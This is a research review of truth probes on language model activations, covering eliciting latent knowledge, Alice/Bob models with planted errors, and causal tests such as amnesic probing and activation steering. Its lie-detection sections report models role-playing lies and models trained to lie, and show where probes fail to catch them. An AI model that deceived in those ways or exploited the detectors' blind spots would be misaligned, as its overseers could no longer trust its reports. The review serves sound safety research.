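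Mallen and colleagues built models for which part of this question has a known answer. They fine-tuned eight language models on 12 tasks so that each model answers correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he considers 12 + 35 = 57 true. Researchers can score a probe on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. In prompts with Bob's name, an AUROC of 1 means the probe's output matches the truth, and 0 means it matches Bob's judgments.

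Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still gave mostly correct answers on Bob's prompts, even though the models output Bob's answers. The activations therefore contained information about the truth that didn't depend on who was answering. This result doesn't completely separate truth from a character's opinion, because Alice is always right. A probe that detects what Alice would say, whoever is answering, would get the same score.

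CCS did much worse when its training data included both Alice and Bob. Mallen and colleagues tested probes on hard questions with Bob's name in the prompt, and measured how much of the gap between following Bob's answers and following the truth each probe closed. CCS closed 54 per cent of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the questions, even though they used the correct answers to choose its sign. PCA closed 54 per cent with the first training set and 36 per cent with the second.

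Adding Bob to the training data probably makes his answers, or the difference between the characters, prominent enough that the probe may find them instead of truth. Training only on Alice's questions avoids this because the character never varies, but it requires knowing in advance which character to trust.

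## How the two kinds of probe compare when labels are wrong or missing

People label statements according to what they believe, so the labels will contain any mistakes they share. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels. Unsupervised probes avoid both problems in principle, and several groups have tested whether they do better in practice.

### What a probe learns from mistaken labels

Suppose people label 1,000 statements and get 50 wrong because they believe common myths. A probe that perfectly tracked truth would match 950 of the labels, while one that perfectly tracked popular belief would match all 1,000. If the model's activations encode both, minimising cross-entropy on these labels favours the probe that tracks popular belief. Testing on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same kind of mistake.

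Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If the labellers had accidentally pressed the wrong key 50 times, nothing in the activations would predict when, and truth would still predict the labels best. Mallen and colleagues therefore gave Bob, the unreliable character in their models, mistakes that follow rules. When Bob judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never". Other researchers had found that the way people wrote such datasets made this shortcut possible.

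If a researcher keeps only the statements that people will reliably label correctly, truth and popular belief will agree on every example, so the data can't determine which of them the probe learns. The difference would appear only on harder questions, where nobody has labels to check the probe against.

Christiano and others named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. A model may contain information that its output doesn't reveal, and people may be unable to check the output. The goal is to find a pattern in the activations that indicates what is true even then. Since nobody could score a direct test, researchers use questions with known answers and withhold some or all of the answers from the method.

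A probe can help even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a person and a probe each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if they made exactly the same mistakes.

### Negated statements

Supervised truth probes can fail even when every label is correct. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The original probes had done well on topics left out of their training, which suggested that they detected a general representation of truth.

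Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They trained ten probes for each test topic and layer and kept the most accurate. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of the negated statements were true. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
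|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | None | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | About companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | None | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | About facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

An accuracy of 37.3 per cent is well below chance, so the probes seem to have partly learned whether a statement would be true without the "not". This matches the statement's actual truth value when it is affirmative and is the opposite when it is negated.

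In the third and sixth rows, the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, but the probes still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different data. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but thought supervised probes would remain vulnerable to such correlations.

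Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, which is trained without labels, but removing the labels didn't solve the problem. According to Schouten and Bloem's summary, CCS failed to learn truth in several settings, possibly because it had learned another feature.

### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements using two directions in the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

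activation = μ + τG + τqP

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the formula becomes μ + τ(G + P), so a difference-in-means probe trained only on them finds the direction G + P. For negated statements, it becomes μ + τ(G − P). The probe's score for a true negated statement, compared with the average for such statements, is

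(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, this is negative, and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. For example, if G is (3, 0) and P is (0, 4), true and false affirmative statements score +25 and −25, but true and false negated ones score −7 and +7. If G and P had the same length, the probe couldn't separate true negated statements from false ones at all. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this, because the P terms cancel in the average over both kinds.

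Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics left out of the training data. G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while P's was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models, from three families, had similar pairs of directions. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" didn't reveal another major direction.

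However, a probe can use more than G and P. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic therefore seems to have its own clues to truth, and the researchers recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic so that no topic's clues dominate.

In theory, CCS avoids the polarity problem when each contrast pair consists of a statement and its negation. Negating a statement reverses both τ and q, so their product stays the same. Subtracting the means leaves the two activations as τG + τP and −τG + τP. Their difference is 2τG, so P cancels without any labels.

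Bürger and colleagues tested CCS with such pairs against three supervised methods. One was their own, which finds G and a direction for polarity, then fits logistic regression to an activation's values along the two. All four methods learned from the same kind of simple factual statements. These are the average accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across training runs:

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-played lies |
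|---|---|---|
| Truth and polarity directions | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Difference-in-means | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

CCS was the least accurate on both tests and varied most between runs, even though its pairs should have removed the polarity problem. But the use of labels doesn't fully explain the results on lies, because logistic regression, which also uses labels, was only 6 points better than CCS and about 15 points worse than the best supervised method.

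### Lies, personas and longer conversations

The role-played lies came from scenarios such as one in which LLaMA3-8B plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Each of the 26 scenarios also had a version with no reason to lie. One of the researchers sorted the 208 responses by hand, and the test used the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Leaving out ambiguous replies probably made the task easier. A probe could also partly separate lies from truthful replies by detecting whether the prompt gave the model a reason to lie.

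von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a paper that Bürger also worked on, give reason to take this concern seriously. They asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were especially common when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same persona prompt, so the prompt couldn't give the answer away.

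Changes in conversation format, task and instructions also limit how well truth probes generalize. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation considerably improved transfer to the longer ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. A simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions and how well they transferred.

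Detection accuracy also depends on how the model came to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies from 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four detectors improved with model capability across 31 models. On the trained models, both activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities were much less accurate. The fourth detector, which read the models' reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

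### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

Mallen and colleagues designed the Alice and Bob models from the last section to test the two difficulties of eliciting latent knowledge together. The models give wrong answers when Bob's name is in the prompt, so their output is unreliable. The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name.

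Training on examples people can label and applying the result to ones they can't is called easy-to-hard generalization. Here the researchers had labels for the hard questions too, but used them only for scoring. They measured the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from activations in his own prompts, and averages 0.53. The ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and averages 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, or about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. These are the averages over all models and tasks:

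| Probe | Labels for fitting | Training questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | Alice's easy ones | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Yes | Alice's easy ones | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Yes | Alice's easy ones | 0.68 |
| CCS | No | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 |
| PCA | No | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 |
| PCA | No | All | 0.36 |
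| CCS | No | All | 0.15 |

Logistic regression and CCS on contrast pairs give the fairest comparison because both use the same activations. Logistic regression, which uses labels, recovered an average share of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for CCS, which is trained without them. The difference depended on the task. On product reviews, CCS recovered 0.93 and logistic regression 0.92, but on the task about implication and contradiction, CCS recovered only 0.35 and logistic regression 0.86.

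The last row shows the results of using CCS as intended, on all the available questions, including those nobody could label. The extra data made CCS perform much worse, as discussed in the last section.

Restricting the training set to Alice's easy questions is a form of supervision, even though CCS never sees a label, because someone has to know that Alice is reliable and that the questions are easy enough to trust her answers. Anyone who knows that could instead use Alice's answers as labels to train a supervised probe, which recovers more of the gap. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

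Mallen and colleagues did find one advantage of unsupervised probes. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in its training data. Supervised probes on later layers sometimes learned the model's output and failed on Bob's questions. CCS and PCA, which are unsupervised, rarely learned the output, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that also tends to learn the correct answer rather than the model's output.

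Choosing the layer carefully reduces the risk for supervised probes. The researchers use the earliest layer where the probe keeps at least 95 per cent of the best layer's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the advantage is 0.40, and 95 per cent of that is 0.38, so they would choose the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88. This rule needs labels only for the trusted questions.

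CCS was also sensitive to the format of the questions. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 0.67 of the gap when all questions followed one template, but −0.01 when they followed a mixture of at least ten. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt in the mixture with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the CCS result to 0.52, a benefit similar to the one Ichmoukhamedov and Martens got from a fixed closing phrase. The same ending lowered the logistic regression result to 0.65.

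Mallen and colleagues also used the trusted questions to detect when the model's output might be unreliable. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual a new question's scores were by comparison. With supervised probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94, without using any examples of Bob's behaviour. The method can flag outputs that need checking, but it doesn't supply the correct answers.

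### Letting the model produce the labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a different method for handling missing labels, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a language model to label a dataset and then trains the model on those labels. ICM chooses labels mainly by their mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can predict each label after seeing the others.

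If the claims "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "9 + 4 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 14" are labelled true, false, true and false, the model can predict any one label from the other three. If they are labelled true, false, false and true, the first two labels fit one rule and the last two fit the opposite rule, so each label is harder to predict. Labelling them false, true, false and true would also follow a consistent rule. But a model trained on ordinary text associates the word "true" with true claims, so this labelling should get a lower score than the correct one, whereas a CCS probe has no such association to indicate which sign means true.

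Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being labelled true. The score for a set of labels is

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and α sets the importance of predictability. There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

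1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most probable after seeing the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. It lowers T and returns to step 2.

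Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. T begins at 10, so a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted. After 1,000 steps, T is about 1.3 and the chance is about 2 per cent.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with CCS for comparison:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Fine-tuning on benchmark or human labels | Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels |
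|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a maths solution correct?) | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | – | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Each human label in the Alpaca training data came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. ICM did better than training on the single human labels. On the blog posts, five annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The model was much better than people at this task, and ICM brought out nearly all of that ability without labels.

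The researchers used the correct answers to choose CCS's layer and sign, which gives CCS an advantage in the comparison. ICM also has an advantage, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while CCS fits only a linear probe to frozen activations. Training a linear probe on ICM's labels would show how much of ICM's lead comes from the labels.

ICM elicits answers using only the probabilities that the model gives to words, without reading activations. It therefore can't show that a model represents something its output never expresses, which a probe for latent knowledge is supposed to do. If every prompt included Bob's name, for instance, ICM would probably make the Alice and Bob models give Bob's answers more consistently.

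ICM also depends on the concept being salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A supervised method could learn this preference from labels, but an unsupervised method gets no information about it.

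### When truth isn't the most salient feature

The poem test is deliberately impossible, because nothing in the prompt mentions the sun. Canavan and colleagues tested cases where the prompt states the task but the examples also vary in some other way. They compared CCS and PCA with a supervised probe trained on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger. They also tested a method similar to ICM that uses less compute, in which a model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again.

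In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and writing the solution in another tense changed most by less than 2. They suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

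They also used real political claims labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the accuracy. When it asked whether the claims were accurate, nearly every method still followed the leaning, except for some that combined many PCA directions.

The probe trained on number comparisons made the same mistake, even though all its labels were about truth. Political content did not vary across the comparisons, so training did not push the probe to ignore it. Labels on easy questions can therefore rule out a distracting feature only if that feature also varies across those questions.

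### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Subtracting the means can also remove information about truth if the same answer is always correct (see the fifth section). CCS and PCA should therefore do badly if the solutions in the training set are all wrong or all right.

Only the second prediction held. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA both did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data, but about as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions. The difference may be because some incorrect solutions are much more obviously wrong than others. If the model's activations reflect this, some variation along the truth direction would remain after the subtraction, while correct solutions might be too similar to leave any.

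The researchers found a less encouraging result with sequences of shell commands, some harmless and some malicious. Nearly all real commands are harmless, so they trained the methods on data that was 99 or 100 per cent harmless. Every method trained on this data had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The imbalance didn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, because it didn't use this data. That probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

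To test how methods handle questions with no correct answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method should score the solutions near the extremes and the political claims near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the total variance in the scores came from the mathematics. If the scores were ±3 for mathematics and ±1 for politics, the share would be 9/(9 + 1) = 90 per cent.

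Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a share below 60 per cent, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If both sets of scores are centred on zero, a share of 60 per cent means the political scores are typically about 82 per cent as large as the mathematical ones. The size of a score was therefore a poor guide to whether the question had an answer. A researcher with labels can train a probe to give claims without an answer a probability of 0.5, but someone first has to identify those claims.

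### Combining labelled and unlabelled data

Unsupervised methods can train a probe on the hard questions themselves, while labels on easy questions can help a probe track truth. Canavan and colleagues tried to get both benefits by training one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard questions and the supervised loss for the easy ones.

They also combined the scores of 128 or 256 random directions or PCA components, hoping that at least some would track truth. In one version, each probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current combination on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Setting these weights requires no labels, but if most of the probes track political leaning, the combined score will too. In another version, each probe's weight depended on its AUROC on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, times as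 much as one at 0.5.

These methods sometimes did better than CCS or the easy-to-hard probe alone, but none reliably solved any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm on some of the datasets, and it didn't change their conclusions.

Another suggested remedy for unbalanced data is to have a weak classifier guess the labels, then use those guesses to choose a more balanced training set. But the classifier might rely on a distracting feature or give confident labels to questions that have no answer. Without correct labels for the real task, a researcher might not notice either mistake.

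## How to test whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read a property that the model never uses. Suppose one coordinate of an activation holds a sentence's tense, and every later layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. A supervised probe could read the tense perfectly, and an unsupervised one might find it too, but the model would give the same answers without that information. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers remove or change it in the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

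### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then fitted probes to predict the tense of new sentences.

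The probes did about equally well in both cases. For a network that averages its activations over the sentence, probe accuracy on tense was 82.8 per cent after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent after training on ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar when the probes predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When the networks started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training data. The control was imperfect because an automatic parser chose the past-tense pairs, and its tense labels matched the standard ones only 89 per cent of the time.

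An artificial task avoids that problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer coordinates retained less information about the "c", perhaps because they had less room for it.

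### Removing a direction

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse at its task. To remove a direction w from an activation h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Afterwards w·h′ is zero for every text, so a probe with the weights w can't tell any two texts apart.

Take the four activations from the second section that difference-in-means couldn't separate with a single threshold, and let the positive ones be true statements and the negative ones false. Logistic regression can separate them with the weights (1, −1). For the activation (2, 0), w·h is 2 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (2, 0) − (1, −1) = (1, 1). The last column instead removes (1, 0), the direction of the difference between the class means:

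| Statement | Activation | After removing (1, −1) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| True | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, 3) |
| False | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| False | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |

Removing the logistic regression direction leaves enough information for a new probe to classify three of the four statements correctly, by calling everything except (0, 0) true. Removing the difference between the means leaves the true and false statements with identical activations, so no probe can separate them.

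Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this kind of projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations, projected out its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier scored no more than one point above the majority baseline. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

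Any change to the activations might hurt the model, so the experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other attached the correct label to each altered activation and retrained the output layer. If adding only the label restores the accuracy, the loss of information about the label can explain the damage.

BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests, and without any removal it was right about 94 per cent of the time. The figures are percentages:

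| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
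| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can read but BERT apparently doesn't use. Probes beat the majority baseline by about 25 points, but removing the boundary information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property (about 0.09 in size), but this result depends heavily on how one scores the probes. For example, named entities had the highest probe accuracy only because one label covers 86 per cent of the words. If we subtract the majority baseline from each probe's accuracy, the same table gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be reliable, so the phrase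 boundaries are better evidence.

A property may matter in earlier layers even if removing it from the last layer has no effect. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed phrase boundaries from each layer in turn, removing them from the middle layers had the largest effect. The model may use the boundaries in those layers and no longer use them by the last layer.

The kinds of mistakes BERT makes after a removal are also informative. When BERT predicted masked words, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate", as we would expect from a model without information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

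### When removal damages other features

INLP can remove far more than the property being tested. For the dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 coordinates. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8 per cent.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the mean of all other examples to the mean of the examples with that label. LEACE also removes one direction per label, and comes with a proof that it erases everything a linear classifier could read about the property. These are their results for dependency labels, in per cent:

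| Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 14.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

All three methods hid the labels from a linear probe about equally well, but BERT's performance fell by an estimated 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE. Most of the damage in the original experiment therefore seems to have come from removing other information. Dependency labels still matter, because the two precise methods did more harm than the random removal they were compared with. INLP's result can't show this, because INLP did less harm than the random removal it was compared with.

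The 2024 paper *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures how completely an intervention changes the target property (C) and how well it preserves other properties (S). It scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them as 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing preserves the other properties but has a C of 0, so its combined score is 0. An intervention with a C of 0.9 and an S of 0.3 has a combined score of 0.45.

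Linear removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers must have rebuilt the tags from information that the linear classifiers missed. If a removal doesn't change the output, the model may still be using the property in another form. Nonlinear interventions can remove more, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may cause more "collateral damage", which makes any change in behaviour harder to explain.

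### Shifting activations along a truth direction

The second kind of test changes the property instead of removing it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true. To find which activations matter, they first ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and on the same sentence with "Chicago", then copied single activations from the first run into the second. The copies that made the answer "TRUE" more probable were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt.

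They then fitted probes to activations at that position, using statements about cities or numbers, and tested the probes on a different subject. Each test prompt contained two labelled examples, followed by a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" for the model to judge true or false. While the model processed the statement, they added the probe's direction to the model's activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true.

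Let D be the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", averaged over the statements. For false statements, the effect of the shift is

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that raises −0.6 to 0.45 has an effect of 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. The effect on true statements has the same form with the roles reversed. These are some of the results:

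| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
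| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

All three methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, but the difference-in-means direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across four sets of true and false training statements. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't predict how much its direction affects the model. The lead of difference-in-means was large on the 13B model but small or absent on the 70B model when turning true statements false. CCS, the unsupervised method, did about as well as logistic regression, so the lack of labels doesn't explain why its effect was weaker than that of difference-in-means. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated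 the difference-in-means test with the city statements and got effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

Some of the difference-in-means lead may come from longer shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation changes the probe's output to the one it gives for the average true statement. For difference-in-means, this shift is the whole difference between the two means, while for any other linear probe it is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's weights, so it is shorter. With the four activations above, the shift is (2, 0) for difference-in-means, which has length 2, and (1, −1) for logistic regression, which has length about 1.4.

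The last two rows of the table give another reason for caution. Their training texts ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable one, and weren't factual statements. A difference-in-means direction from these texts classified statements poorly overall but still had an effect of 0.70. Among the Spanish translations, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a direction for probable text could also change the answers. Repeating the shifts on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would distinguish an effect of truth from an effect of text probability.

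The ranking of methods may not hold for other models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted activations in 48 combinations of model and dataset, and a direction labelled "MD", apparently short for mean difference, had the weakest effect.

### Separating and translating directions

Schouten and Bloem distinguish two meanings of "the truth direction". The separating direction is the set of weights that best divides true statements from false ones. The translating direction is the direction an activation has to move in for the model to treat a true statement as false.

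The four activations from the removal example show how the two can differ. Let τ be +1 for true and −1 for false, and let b be another feature, such as the statement's topic, with a value of 0 or 3. All four activations then follow the formula

activation = (1, 0) + τ(1, 0) + b(1, 1)

Changing only τ moves an activation along (1, 0), so that is the translating direction. But a probe with weights (1, 0) can't separate the classes, because b also affects the first coordinate. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels b, since (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0, and gives both true statements a score of 2 and both false ones a score of 0. So (1, −1) is the separating direction, at 45 degrees to the translating one.

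Suppose we want to turn the true statement at (5, 3) into a false one. Subtracting (2, 0) gives (3, 3), the activation of the false statement with the same b. Subtracting (1, −1) gives (4, 4), which the probe also scores 0. But in the formula, (4, 4) corresponds to τ = −1 and b = 4, so this shift changes both the truth value and b, and none of the statements had b = 4.

In this example, b is equally common among true and false statements, and the two features overlap only in their directions. If b is also correlated with truth in the data, difference-in-means goes wrong too. Suppose two of every three true statements have b = 3, but one of every three false statements does. The class means are then (4, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0). Contrast pairs avoid this if b is the same within each pair, because the difference between the true and the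 false member is always (2, 0).

A probe's weights depend partly on which other features the probe had to cancel in its training data, so they are not necessarily the direction in which the model represents truth. If another feature varied in a new dataset, the best weights could change even though the model hadn't. Two probes can also have very different weights and still read the same feature, so a low cosine similarity between their weights doesn't show that they read different features.

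CCS looks for a separating direction, because its loss is lowest when the two members of a pair have opposite scores. PCA on the differences within pairs looks for a translating direction. This may partly explain why Fry and colleagues found such different directions with the two methods. The eigenproblem version of CCS gives the same answer for both.

### Which parts of a probe matter to the model

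Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have examined more closely which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

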